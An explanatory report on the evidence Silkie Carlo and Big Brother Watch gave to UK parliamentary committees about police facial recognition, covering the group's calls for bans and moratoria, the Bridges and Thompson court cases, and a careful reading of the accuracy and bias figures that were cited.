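# Silkie Carlo's evidence to Parliament on facial recognition

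## What evidence has Silkie Carlo given to Parliament, and on which technologies?

Silkie Carlo directs Big Brother Watch, a British privacy and civil liberties campaign group. Since 2017, Carlo has answered questions at four or more hearings of parliamentary select committees where facial recognition came up, and Big Brother Watch has also sent committees written evidence. Facial recognition is software that identifies people by measuring their faces. Most of Carlo's evidence on it concerns the police.

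Carlo previously worked mainly on technology as a senior advocacy officer at Liberty, a human rights membership organisation. At a hearing for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, said Carlo's work at Big Brother Watch combined lobbying, litigation, investigations and public campaigns. He also mentioned that Carlo had given evidence to the European Parliament and the German Bundestag.

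Committees call campaigners partly because they collect information that public bodies do not volunteer. Big Brother Watch sent more than 50 freedom of information requests for its report *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018), and Carlo has watched police use the cameras in the street. Campaigners are also advocates with settled views, and committees usually hear the other side. In the Lords inquiry of 2021, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee heard from Carlo in October, from the chief scientific adviser to the police chiefs' council and two police and crime commissioners in November, and from the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, in January 2022.

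### How a select committee inquiry works

A select committee is a group of MPs, peers or both that investigates a subject and makes recommendations to the government. It opens an inquiry with a call for evidence, which sets out questions and a deadline. The UK Parliament page for one recent Home Affairs Committee call lists typical conditions. The committee does not accept material that has already appeared elsewhere or help with individual cases, and it decides which submissions to publish.

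Members then invite some people to answer questions in public, and a focused submission helps a person get chosen. The Lords committee launched its call for evidence in July 2021, alerted more than 300 potentially interested parties, received 55 written submissions and heard from 20 witnesses. The chair told Carlo and another witness, Peter Dawson of the Prison Reform Trust, that each had written about a particular tool, and asked them to start there.

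Parliament publishes a transcript, and witnesses have a short period to correct it. The 2021 transcript is corrected, but the stored transcript of the 2025 human rights hearing is not, so neither Carlo nor the members had yet had the chance to fix errors in it. When Carlo began to describe a pending judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition, Lord Alton stepped in because the committee could not discuss the details of an active case.

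The committee finally writes a report, and the government replies and may reject any recommendation. The government has two months to reply, according to *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's web summary of one of its reports. Ministers do not always meet this deadline. The Home Affairs Committee published a report on policing on 25 October 2018, and the government's reply, *Policing for the future* (2019), came out on 15 March 2019.

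### Three kinds of facial recognition

Live facial recognition scans the faces of everyone who passes a camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist, a set of face images the police have chosen. In its written evidence to the Lords inquiry (published as NTL0037), Big Brother Watch used a description of the process from South Wales Police. The computer first finds a face in the image, then turns it into numbers that represent the position, size and shape of the features. Finally, it compares those numbers with the ones it holds for the faces in the database.

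The comparison measures how alike the two pictures are. If the likeness passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the pictures and decides whether to stop the person. An alert is a true match if it names the right person and a false alert if it names the wrong one. If the police lower the threshold, the system will miss fewer people on the watchlist but raise more false alerts.

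The system measures and compares the faces of everyone in view of the camera, including the great majority who are on no list. At the hearing for the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), Carlo compared this to a border check that takes place in a public space and in real time. According to Big Brother Watch, in 2018 South Wales Police kept for 12 months photographs of people the system had wrongly matched, while the Metropolitan Police kept them for 30 days. Both forces then used NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC.

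With retrospective facial recognition, an officer takes a face from a photograph or recorded footage and searches for it in a database. The footage might come from a surveillance camera, a member of the public or an officer's body-worn camera. Carlo called the technology "more like a forensic capability" and told the Lords that the databases could be police ones, social media or almost anything else.

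Big Brother Watch uses the term "static facial matching" for comparing one isolated image with a database. Passport gates do this, and so do police when they check a suspect's picture against the Police National Database, which includes custody photographs.

There is no sharp line between static matching and retrospective search. In 2021 Baroness Hallett, a former judge, asked Carlo about serious crimes where a surveillance camera had captured an image of the perpetrator. Carlo replied that police had long compared single images of that sort with custody photographs, but that the newer software went much further because it could match footage in general against potentially any type of database. On this account, the two differ in how much footage police put in and which databases they search, since the software finds, measures and compares faces in much the same way. Alex Pirlot de Corbion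 of Privacy International, who sat beside Carlo in 2025, used "static" as another word for retrospective. A figure for "retrospective" searches may well therefore include searches that Big Brother Watch would call static matching.

### Which forces had used each by 2021

In NTL0037, Big Brother Watch named five forces that had deployed live facial recognition: the Metropolitan Police, South Wales Police, Greater Manchester Police, Humberside Police and Leicestershire Police (which it called "Leicester Police").

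These five police forces had used facial recognition to very different extents. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had deployed it repeatedly since 2016, at sports matches, concerts, shopping centres, the Notting Hill Carnival, Remembrance Sunday and one peaceful demonstration. The Home Office funded South Wales Police to lead nationally, with £2 million according to NTL0037 and £2.6 million according to Big Brother Watch's 2018 report. Greater Manchester Police deployed it once, for six months in 2018, at the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre. Big Brother Watch said an estimated 15 million people were scanned there before the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who then oversaw public camera systems, intervened.

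Facial recognition was not in constant use when Carlo gave evidence. The Metropolitan Police had announced on 24 January 2020 that it would move from trials to operational use across London, but it stopped the following month because of the pandemic. By then it had spent more than £240,000 on hardware and software alone.

The group named four forces that were running trials of retrospective facial recognition: Hampshire, Humberside, North Wales and South Yorkshire. Humberside is the only force on both lists. All four were testing software from Reveal that compares pictures and video from the public or from body-worn cameras with police databases. The trials had come to light only in July 2021, the month the Lords committee called for evidence.

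Big Brother Watch said police carry out static matching through the Police National Database, but it did not list the forces that do so. Carlo told the Lords that police had used facial recognition on custody images for many years.

The submission also covers private landowners. South Yorkshire Police shared images with the Meadowhall shopping centre in Sheffield during a secret trial, and the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police shared images with the estate around King's Cross station in London. The evidence is weaker for a Birmingham conference centre and a Liverpool museum. Each first said that the police had some part in its use of the technology, but both claims were later denied.

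### The record of evidence

The table lists evidence given by Carlo, or in Big Brother Watch's name, on facial recognition or policing more widely. It omits Carlo's evidence on unrelated subjects.

| Date | Committee and inquiry | Form | Given by | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 November 2017 | Commons Science and Technology, "Algorithms in decision-making" | Oral | Carlo, for Liberty | Algorithms in policing and intelligence, including facial recognition |
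| Undated | Home Affairs, "Policing for the future" | Written | Big Brother Watch | Policing |
| July to October 2021 | Lords Justice and Home Affairs, "New technologies and the application of the law" | Written (NTL0037) | Big Brother Watch | Live facial recognition, predictive policing, digital evidence |
| 12 October 2021 | The same inquiry | Oral | Carlo, as director | Live and retrospective facial recognition, static matching |
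| 18 September 2024 | Lords Justice and Home Affairs | Written | Big Brother Watch | Live facial recognition in shops |
| 29 October 2025 | Joint Committee on Human Rights, "Human rights and the regulation of AI" | Oral | Carlo, as director | AI in public services, including police facial recognition |
| 18 November 2025 | Home Affairs, digital forms of identification | Oral | Carlo, as director | Digital identity and its link to facial recognition |

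Carlo gave evidence for Liberty to the inquiry behind UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*, as both the report's witness list and the UK Parliament transcript show. Facial recognition was a side issue that day. Carlo's main concern was the Data Protection Bill, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made purely by machine, but with broad exemptions for law enforcement and the intelligence services. Police defended facial recognition by saying that an officer checks every match, but Carlo argued that under the exemption the law would not require that check. Big Brother Watch sent its own written evidence to the same inquiry, but that submission should not be attributed to Carlo, who was speaking for Liberty at the time.

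The same committee also looked at biometrics, the use of bodily features such as fingerprints and faces to identify people. The only witnesses in UK Parliament's *Biometrics strategy and forensic services* (2018) were the Forensic Science Regulator, a Home Office minister and an official. The committee returned to the subject in the inquiry that led to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator*. On 21 March 2019, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner noted in *The debate on automatic facial recognition continues* (2019) that police use of facial recognition had come before the committee that week. One clear link between the 2019 inquiry and Carlo's later evidence is a passage Big Brother Watch quoted in NTL0037, in which the Metropolitan Police acknowledged concern about how its system responded to different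 demographic groups.

Big Brother Watch's written evidence to the Home Affairs Committee's "Policing for the future" inquiry is the entry least certain to date from Carlo's time as director. The inquiry began in January 2017, before Carlo joined Big Brother Watch, and the committee reported in October 2018. Big Brother Watch's online list of its work gives no date for the evidence but places it among items from 2018 and 2019, which suggests that Carlo was director when it was submitted.

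The 2021 Lords inquiry is the fullest source for Carlo's evidence. It took place the year after the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The written submission, NTL0037, is in the group's name, but Carlo told the committee "I submitted written evidence", so it is reasonable to read it alongside her oral answers. Baroness Chakrabarti, one of the questioners, began by declaring that she and Carlo had worked together at Liberty. When the Justice and Home Affairs Committee held a short inquiry into live facial recognition in December 2023, it did not recall Carlo, though it did recall Karen Yeung, a law professor who had appeared alongside her in 2021.

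Big Brother Watch wrote to that committee again the following September, this time about facial recognition in shops. Big Brother Watch (2024) reported that staff had approached and accused members of the public after a system flagged them. The group was supporting one person who was on a watchlist for an alleged theft, but neither the retailer nor Facewatch, the company behind the system, could produce any evidence of the theft. These watchlists belong to businesses, so the submission does not bear directly on police powers.

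By 2025 Carlo was presenting facial recognition as one case among many. Carlo also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a tool that Durham police used to predict reoffending, a welfare algorithm, and a score that helped decide who received a liver transplant. Carlo raised the use of the passport and immigration databases for facial recognition searches, which had not featured in the 2021 evidence.

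Carlo raised that concern in person with the Home Affairs Committee less than three weeks later. According to the UK Parliament transcript of 18 November 2025, Carlo answered questions about the government's plan for a mandatory digital ID. Carlo expected the scheme to hold facial data on around 50 million British adults and millions of foreign nationals, and feared that the police would eventually search it as they already searched passport photographs.

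Carlo is not known to have appeared at a committee hearing in 2026. The Home Affairs Committee continued its digital ID inquiry, but members questioned only ministers and officials at the 3 March hearing, published as *New digital forms of ID* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026). In February, Big Brother Watch made a long submission on facial recognition, but it was to a Home Office consultation on a new legal framework for police use of the technology, so it is not evidence to Parliament (Big Brother Watch, 2026).

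## Did Carlo ask for a ban, a pause or a law, and on what grounds?

In 2021 Carlo asked the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee for all three, each for a different use of facial recognition. She wanted Parliament to ban the authorities from using live facial recognition openly in public places. She wanted a moratorium on the retrospective tools that police forces were starting to acquire, because no controls or safeguards were in place. She accepted that police could usefully compare a single picture of a suspect with custody photographs, as long as Parliament legislated for it and the database was proportionate. She said the existing database was not, because it held 20 million images and the Biometrics Commissioner had said that several hundred thousand of them were there unlawfully.

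Carlo demanded a ban only on the overt use of facial recognition in public spaces, meaning use that the police do not conceal. She excluded the intelligence agencies, which she said might believe that the Investigatory Powers Act, the law governing covert state surveillance, already allowed them to use facial recognition in some circumstances. She also excluded airports, which she said needed "completely different kinds of rules".

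Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)* calls on Parliament to prohibit both live and "retroactive" facial recognition surveillance, with no exception for serious crime. Baroness Chakrabarti had read it that way and asked Carlo whether any use would be acceptable. Carlo replied with a comparison to DNA, saying that nobody would accept the state collecting everyone's DNA all the time, but that if police had a clip from a serious crime scene and no other way to identify the suspect, a retrospective search might be a useful tool. The written submission describes single-image matching separately and does not ask for a ban on it, so the two agree there. On searches of footage, the submission is stricter, calling for a prohibition where Carlo asked for a suspension.

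Carlo also gave two slightly different accounts of the ban on live use. In one, Parliament would prohibit the technology and anyone who saw a future for it could then make the case, which is close to a moratorium with the burden of proof on the police. But the chair, Baroness Hamwee, asked whether Carlo meant "not at all" or "not until there is regulation". Carlo answered that she could not envisage any way that overt live use in public could be compatible with the right to a private life, which implies that regulation would not be enough.

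### The argument in four steps

The right in question is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Carlo's case against live facial recognition comes down to four premises:

1. No Act of Parliament expressly permits or limits police use of the technology.
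2. Officers therefore choose for themselves whom to look for and where to put the cameras.
3. Scanning everyone who walks past interferes with the private life of each of them.
4. No safeguard could make interference on that scale proportionate.

Carlo explained that the police relied on the common law, the Human Rights Act and the Data Protection Act, and did not claim to have an Act specific to facial recognition. She thought this a weak foundation partly because she believed the government of the day was attacking both Acts, and a change to either could alter the rules on facial recognition without any debate about them.

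Carlo used a Remembrance Sunday deployment to show how much choice officers had over who went on a watchlist. She said that watchlist consisted essentially of people with mental health problems whom the police were not seeking to arrest. South Wales Police had put protesters on watchlists for intelligence purposes.

A statute could address both of these complaints. Parliament could specify who may go on a watchlist, where cameras may go and who must approve them, and Carlo herself said facial recognition would be relatively straightforward to legislate for. But even under the most careful Act, the cameras would still measure the faces of people not suspected of anything. If that is disproportionate in itself, only a ban would prevent it; otherwise, Carlo's other points are arguments for a good law.

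In 2021 Carlo supported the claim about proportionality mainly with the system's results, comparing the few true matches with the very large number of scans. That argument gets weaker as the software improves, and by October 2025 she relied on it less. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Metropolitan Police's algorithm had "got a lot better" and that accuracy was not the central issue. She asked members to imagine an officer at Westminster station taking a fingerprint from every passenger and promising to throw it away afterwards. In her view, the speed of facial recognition makes it more intrusive, because it lets the police do this to enormous numbers of people.

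The fingerprinting comparison helps explain why deletion does not settle the matter, but it is less useful as a measure of the harm. Fingerprinting a passenger means stopping them, whereas most people who pass a facial recognition camera lose no time and may not notice it. Carlo answers that people who know they may be identified behave differently, and may stay away from a protest. This "chilling effect" would not require a match, but it is hard to measure, and she gave the committees no estimate of it.

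### What the Court of Appeal decided in Bridges

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments of facial recognition in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds. It found that the force's use of the cameras was not in accordance with the law, because its policies left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. It also found that the data protection impact assessment was deficient, and that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Karen Yeung told the Lords that the supplier had assured the court the training data was representative, but had not shown it to the court or the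 police.

*Bridges* supports Carlo's complaint about police discretion. It does not show that only an Act of Parliament can fix the problem, since a police force could also tighten its own policy.

Baroness Hallett thought the court had also said that the use of the cameras was not disproportionate, while Carlo understood that it had made no judgment on proportionality. Hallett was right. The court did not strictly need to decide the point, because it had already found for Bridges on the law, but it considered his argument and rejected it. The judges agreed with the lower court that the potential benefits outweighed the slight effect on Bridges. They added that a slight effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it too.

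Carlo correctly described why the police lost, but she missed a passage that bears on the most important step in her own argument. That step depends on adding up the interference across everyone the cameras scan, which the court refused to do. The court ruled on two short deployments, so another court could still reach a different view of permanent cameras or a much larger network.

### The peers' difficult cases

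Hallett gave the example of serious crimes caught on camera. Carlo replied that comparing one image of a suspect with a proportionate custody database was "light years away" from scanning everyone in a street. She wanted the moratorium to cover only the newer tools that search footage more widely.

This is a reasonable line to draw, but during a moratorium the police could not search a wider database, and such a search might be the only way to find suspects who have never been in custody. Carlo had already conceded to Chakrabarti that it could be useful in a serious case.

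Lord Ricketts, whose background was in national security, said he was always uncomfortable with outright bans because exceptional cases come up. His example was the chemical weapon poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, where he believed public camera footage had helped investigators trace the suspects from Gatwick Airport to Salisbury and back. Carlo replied that her evidence was about overt use in public spaces and that national security raised different issues. Her reply limited the scope of the ban but did not say what should happen in such a case. Ricketts was also describing recorded footage examined afterwards, which a ban on live scanning would not have prevented. The moratorium on retrospective tools might have prevented it if the police, rather than the intelligence agencies, had wanted to use them.

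Baroness Shackleton asked about deterrence. Nobody can count the crimes that people do not commit because they fear the cameras. Carlo answered that the cameras will also deter some people from going to protests. She also said that she had seen the police hide their van behind corrugated iron at an early deployment, but that by February 2020 officers were handing out leaflets and putting up signs. A fugitive who read the signs would walk another way. If so, openness makes the system fairer to the public but less useful for catching people, though avoiding the area could also be a form of deterrence.

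Shackleton later suggested that the problem was what officers did with a match, and asked whether the law could make them go to a judge or a very senior officer before stopping anyone. Carlo said this would bring the police "back to square one". She argued that live recognition works because officers can intervene at once, and that if they already want to arrest the person on the watchlist, they should be out looking for them. She saw no positive use for harvesting the public's biometric data in bulk.

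Carlo's objection to seeking a judge's approval after a match is persuasive, since the person would be gone before the judge replied. But a judge could approve the watchlist and the location before the cameras were switched on. Neither of them discussed that possibility, which would answer the complaint about police discretion but not the one about scanning everyone.

Finally, the chair asked about missing people. Carlo said that no one seemed to have properly evaluated the ethics or the effect on mental health, and that tracking millions of people across a city to find those who do not want to be found would be disproportionate "on any account". She chose the most extreme example and did not address narrower uses, such as a camera used at one railway station for one afternoon to find one missing child, where a complete ban is harder to justify.

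### Smaller requests

Carlo and Big Brother Watch also asked for measures covering algorithms across the public sector. The written evidence called for a public register of technologies used in applying the law, an inventory of information-sharing agreements between public bodies and companies, and compulsory bias testing of software that the police and criminal justice system use in decisions. Carlo supported publishing equality assessments with the register, but warned that the equality duty lets an authority identify a discriminatory effect and still deploy the system without showing that it has eliminated the effect.

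Carlo said that NEC had approached police forces and at first supplied live facial recognition at little or no cost, and that forces had therefore adopted it without first asking why they needed it. She wanted stricter procurement rules but said she had no expertise in how they should work.

Big Brother Watch also wanted the Data Protection Act to define an automated decision as one without meaningful human input. Otherwise, an official can legally turn a computer's recommendation into a human decision just by ticking a box to accept it. Carlo was cautious about relying on even genuine human review, because she feared it would become an excuse to drop other safeguards and would leave it unclear who was responsible.

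### Does Big Brother Watch still want a ban?

Big Brother Watch's submission to the Lords in September 2024 extended the argument to shops, where a law limited to police powers would have no effect. The group had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, in July 2022 about the Southern Co-op's use of Facewatch. The regulator found that Facewatch's policies had broken data protection law, but only gave advice.

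By February 2026, Big Brother Watch was asking Parliament, in its *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework*, to explicitly ban everyone except law enforcement from using mass facial recognition in places open to the public. It argues that data protection law already prohibits most of what shops do with the technology, but that the regulator has failed to enforce it. It also considers it perverse to regulate the police more strictly than a supermarket using the same software, especially as the Human Rights Act does not bind companies as it does public bodies.

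Carlo's own recommendation in October 2025 was broader. Tom Gordon MP asked each witness for one or two priorities, and she asked for "an EU-style AI Act or a digital Bill of rights", a single law that would regulate AI according to risk and set red lines. She did not repeat the call for a ban on live facial recognition. This is weak evidence that she had dropped it, because Gordon had asked about AI in general, and earlier in the hearing Carlo had said that the Equality and Human Rights Commission and 130 human rights groups wanted police to stop using the technology. Her choice of model is significant because the European Union's AI Act generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public, with some exceptions.

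In its February 2026 submission, Big Brother Watch asks Parliament to prohibit police use of live facial recognition entirely or, failing that, to treat the EU Act as the minimum standard. According to the submission, EU police may use the technology to find a suspect only where strictly necessary and only for listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Metropolitan Police's definition of serious crime starts at one year. Big Brother Watch wants the new law to name the offences, since a government could otherwise widen the use of the cameras by increasing sentences. It also wants to prevent the police from justifying a deployment by one serious crime and then filling the watchlist with people suspected of minor ones.

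The group wanted to prohibit retrospective searches in 2021 but has since softened its position. It would now allow a search when police suspect the person in the image of a sexual or violent offence, terrorism or burglary, the categories that already govern how long police can keep fingerprints and DNA. It would allow officers to identify people on the spot with a mobile device only in exceptional cases.

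The submission states that indiscriminate mass surveillance can never be proportionate. If that is true, a four-year threshold for live use does not solve the problem, because the cameras must still scan everybody to find the one serious suspect. The EU standard makes most sense as a fallback, because the government had already announced a large expansion, and a group that asked only for a ban would have had little to say about the conditions.

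Big Brother Watch's public statements since then have put more emphasis on conditions for police use. Its *Facial recognition fight*, published after a court defeat in April 2026, calls for safeguards so that police use the technology "only in the most serious cases". In June, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the group called for a moratorium, urging the Metropolitan Police to halt deployment until Parliament legislates. A complete ban remains the group's first preference in its most detailed statement, but it now also argues for terms on which live use could be lawful.

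### The case against the Metropolitan Police

In May 2024 Carlo and Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, began a judicial review. A judicial review tests whether a public body has acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise. Two High Court judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

Carlo's court case was much narrower than her evidence to Parliament. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) records that the claimants challenged the force's September 2024 policy for leaving officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition. They said the policy therefore did not meet the standard of "law" that the Convention requires for interference with private life, free expression and assembly. They did not argue that the technology was unlawful in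 principle, that the police lacked the power to use it, or that the policy was disproportionate. *Bridges* may explain this choice, since the Court of Appeal had accepted the argument about discretion in that case and rejected the one about proportionality.

The policy allows deployments only at crime hotspots or places linked to missing people, in security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be present. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation and a written assessment of proportionality, including the effect on protest. The claimants said the hotspot category still covered large parts of London, and objected that police could identify a hotspot partly from "operational experience". The judges read that phrase as the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, and not an officer's hunch. They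 held that a power can be broad without being arbitrary, provided clear rules constrain it, and that this policy had the criteria missing in *Bridges*.

The court also criticised Carlo's evidence. It accepted that she had experience of watching deployments, but found that she had acted as an advocate and that much of what she said was opinion. It excluded large parts of her statements or gave them no weight. Parliamentary committees have no rule against such evidence and expect campaigners to argue, so the court's criticism does not discredit her testimony to them, but it is a reason to check her factual claims against other sources.

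Some lawyers dispute the result. The Administrative Court Blog's *In Accordance With Law* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong on the central question of whether a very broad discretion can satisfy the Convention. Page (2026) separately argues, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch said it supported Thompson's attempt to appeal. No decision on permission to appeal is known.

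The judgment seriously weakens one version of the claim that the law is inadequate, unless a higher court overturns it. Carlo had told MPs and peers in 2025 that there was "no meaningful restriction in law" on live facial recognition. The High Court found that the Metropolitan Police's policy, together with the general law, restricts it enough to satisfy the Convention. The ruling does not cover other forces' policies, and the court did not decide whether scanning on the present scale is proportionate because nobody asked it to.

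The ruling also does not resolve the democratic complaint that Parliament has never voted on the technology. The safeguards that satisfied the judges are in a document that the force wrote and can rewrite. Big Brother Watch says the force narrowed that document only after the legal action began, by removing broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" of other people on the list. An Act would make such limits harder for the police to relax. That is a good argument for legislation, but it does not show that the legislation has to be a ban.

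## Do the figures in Carlo's evidence support the case?

Carlo's 2021 figures fairly described the Metropolitan Police's early use of live facial recognition, but they no longer describe how well the force's system performs. She told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the force had made eleven true matches in four or five years, and that 93% of its matches over that period were false.

### Working out the 93%

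The 93% figure is the share of alerts that were false. The eleven true matches made up the other 7%, so the system raised about 157 alerts (11 ÷ 0.07), and about 146 of them named the wrong person.

The police usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Carlo said the force had scanned "tens, if not hundreds, of thousands" of people, while Karen Yeung put the number at 500,000. On Yeung's figure, the 146 false alerts come to 0.03% of faces, or about one in 3,400. If the force scanned only 100,000 faces, the rate was 0.15%, or about one in 700. A critic can therefore correctly say that 93% of alerts were wrong, and the police can correctly say that the system wrongly flagged a small fraction of 1% of the faces it scanned.

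The two numbers are so far apart because hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the list. The system recognises seven of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. That produces seven true matches and about 100 false alerts, so 93% of the alerts are false. If 100 of the people were on the list instead, the same system would recognise 70 of them and still raise about 100 false alerts, so 59% of the alerts would be false.

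An officer deciding whether to stop someone can use the share of alerts that are false to judge how far to trust an alert. The rate of false alerts per face scanned measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. It is a poor measure of usefulness, since a system that never raised an alert would get a perfect score. Neither figure measures how many wanted people the cameras missed, or whether police would have caught the people they spotted anyway.

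In NTL0037, Big Brother Watch gave different figures, an average of 95% and a maximum of 98%. Both come from its 2018 report, *Face Off*. The Metropolitan Police's system had raised 104 alerts, of which 102 were wrong (98%), and about 91% of South Wales Police's alerts were wrong. The 95% is the simple average of the two percentages. Carlo's 93% covers only the Metropolitan Police, but it includes alerts up to February 2020, when the force stopped using the cameras.

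The force's results had improved by 2020. It had two true matches by 2018 and eleven by 2020, so nine of the roughly 53 alerts in between were correct and about 83% were false. The 98% figure may also come largely from a single event. Carlo told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2025 that 99 of the 100 or 101 alerts at one Notting Hill Carnival were wrong.

Big Brother Watch worded its written claim badly when it said the cameras had been "misidentifying innocent people up to 98% of the time". The 98% applies only to the people the system flagged, but a reader could take it to mean that the cameras misidentified nearly everyone who walked past.

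### Tests of the London trials

The Metropolitan Police commissioned an independent review of its facial recognition trials from the University of Essex. Carlo called the review damning and said it found severe accuracy problems and a real chance that a court would rule the trials unlawful. The researchers attended six trials and could verify eight of 42 alerts as correct. Critics often quoted the remaining 81% as the share of people wrongly flagged, but that figure includes some alerts that nobody could check.

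The force also evaluated the trials with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In January 2020 it reported that the system recognised about 70% of the people on a watchlist who walked past, and wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000. That rate fits a total nearer 150,000 faces, which is within Carlo's range. Yeung's count of 500,000 does not fit, because it would mean 500 false alerts.

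Yeung's more basic objection was that the London trials could not measure how many suspects the system missed. Police in Germany and France had tested the technology on volunteers, so they knew who was in the crowd. The London police looked for real suspects, and if one walked past unnoticed, nobody found out. Yeung added that the force kept changing its methods from one trial to the next.

Carlo was right about the suspects, but she went too far in saying that there was no data on missed matches. She had just told the committee that the evaluation used the force's own officers. If police know which officers walked past, they can count how many the system failed to recognise. The result may still be too favourable, because an officer taking part in a test has no reason to avoid the camera.

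Carlo's claim about sex bias came from the same evaluation. She said the system was significantly less likely to match women correctly, which would mean a wanted woman is more likely than a wanted man to walk past unnoticed. NTL0037 describes a different error. It says that the force's senior technologist, Johanna Morley, admitted in 2019 that the system misidentified women more often than men, which would mean an innocent woman is more likely to attract an officer's attention. Only the second error is unfair to the public, and the submission's evidence for it is Morley's remark at a presentation and Big Brother Watch's own sightings of women flagged as wanted men.

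The group also cited studies in which commercial software misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with 1% for light-skinned men. But guessing a face's sex is a different task from finding a particular person, and none of the products the group named was the NEC software that the police used. A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was more relevant. According to ID Tech, the study tested 189 algorithms and found that African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched when the software searched many faces. That was a good reason to test the police's system for bias. Big Brother Watch says it asked the force several times between 2017 and 2019 whether it would run such tests, and that the force declined because it did not see bias as an issue.

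### The people the cameras picked out

In February 2019, a live system in Romford misidentified a black 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Big Brother Watch staff saw four plainclothes officers surround him and pull him into a side street. The officers held his arms, questioned him, took his phone and checked his fingerprints, then let him go after ten minutes.

Facial recognition misidentified Shaun Thompson five years later, in February 2024, near London Bridge station. Carlo, who was there, said officers held him for about half an hour, treated him "quite badly" and very nearly arrested him. Thompson told the BBC the stop was intimidating and aggressive. Carlo and Thompson later brought a judicial review together, so neither is a neutral witness, but the misidentification is not in doubt.

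These cases show that having an officer check each alert does not always prevent a mistake, and that a mistake can be frightening even if it ends without an arrest. They cannot show how often this happens, because campaigners go to deployments to look for errors and publicise those they find, while nobody publicises the thousands of people who walk past without incident. Two cases also cannot establish racial bias, which requires comparing error rates between groups.

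The Remembrance Sunday deployment raised a different problem, because its watchlist came from the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a unit that assesses people with obsessions about public figures. Carlo used this list to explain why the force had more true matches than arrests, since police did not want to arrest the people on it. Police might reply that such a person can be dangerous without having committed a crime. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, later said that the watchlist for the King's coronation included fixated individuals who might do harm there. Better software would not settle this dispute, because such a list could be unjustified even if the system identified everyone on it correctly.

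### What the police told Parliament in 2023

Chiswick gave evidence to both Houses that year. Dawn Butler MP put the 81% figure to her at the hearing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Chiswick said she did not recognise the figure, and that the force's last six deployments had produced four true alerts, no false ones and two arrests. Butler's figure came from the Essex review of much earlier trials, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Four alerts are also too few to establish an error rate.

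By December Chiswick had more data, and she told peers on the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that 19 deployments had led to 26 arrests and two false alerts (*Live facial recognition*, 2023). If each arrest followed a true match, at most 7% of alerts were false, compared with Carlo's 93%. Mark Travis of South Wales Police said his force had scanned 819,943 people in a year with "zero errors". He was counting false alerts, so the system may still have missed people on the watchlist.

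Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory had by then tested the NEC software under controlled conditions. His *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) used recruited volunteers and a large set of police images, so it could measure missed matches as well as false ones. He told MPs that the live system recognised about 90% of the people it should have. It did best with Asian women and worst with black women, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

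The number of false matches depended on the match threshold. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory searched a list of 178,000 images and found no false matches at a threshold of 0.64 or higher. It found eight between 0.60 and 0.62, with no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, which Mansfield believed the force did not use, the system was more likely to misidentify black people.

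A statistically insignificant result does not show that a system is fair, particularly when it comes from only eight errors. Mansfield himself said that no test could ever prove there was no bias. Carlo argued similarly in 2025 that the trial was small, and added that it was not good enough to "tweak the settings" until discrimination became insignificant. Her objection to adjusting the settings is less convincing, because police have to choose some threshold and should choose a fair one. The important question is whether anything obliges them to keep to it.

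The police said less about how much the cameras helped. Graham Stringer MP asked Chiswick whether she could show more arrests and convictions than there would otherwise have been. She listed arrests for serious offences but had no such comparison, and said the force was still working out how to evaluate the benefits. She told peers about seven arrests in Croydon in one evening, which she said police could not have made without the technology. One was on suspicion of rape and burglary, and another for failing to appear over a road traffic offence. Yeung said none of the force's eight arrests in 2022 had been for a serious crime.

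### The figures for 2025

In October 2025 Carlo estimated that police had scanned around 3 million faces that year, and that fewer than 0.1% of scans had led to an identification and an arrest. Two days later the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported 962 arrests from more than three million faces in the year to September, or about 0.03%. Carlo's estimate was for police across the country, but the London figures support her claim that the rate was below 0.1%.

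Her percentage is a poor measure of whether the cameras work, though. Hardly anyone who passes a camera is wanted, so even a perfect system would lead to very few arrests per scan. It better measures how many people police scan for each arrest, which has varied greatly.

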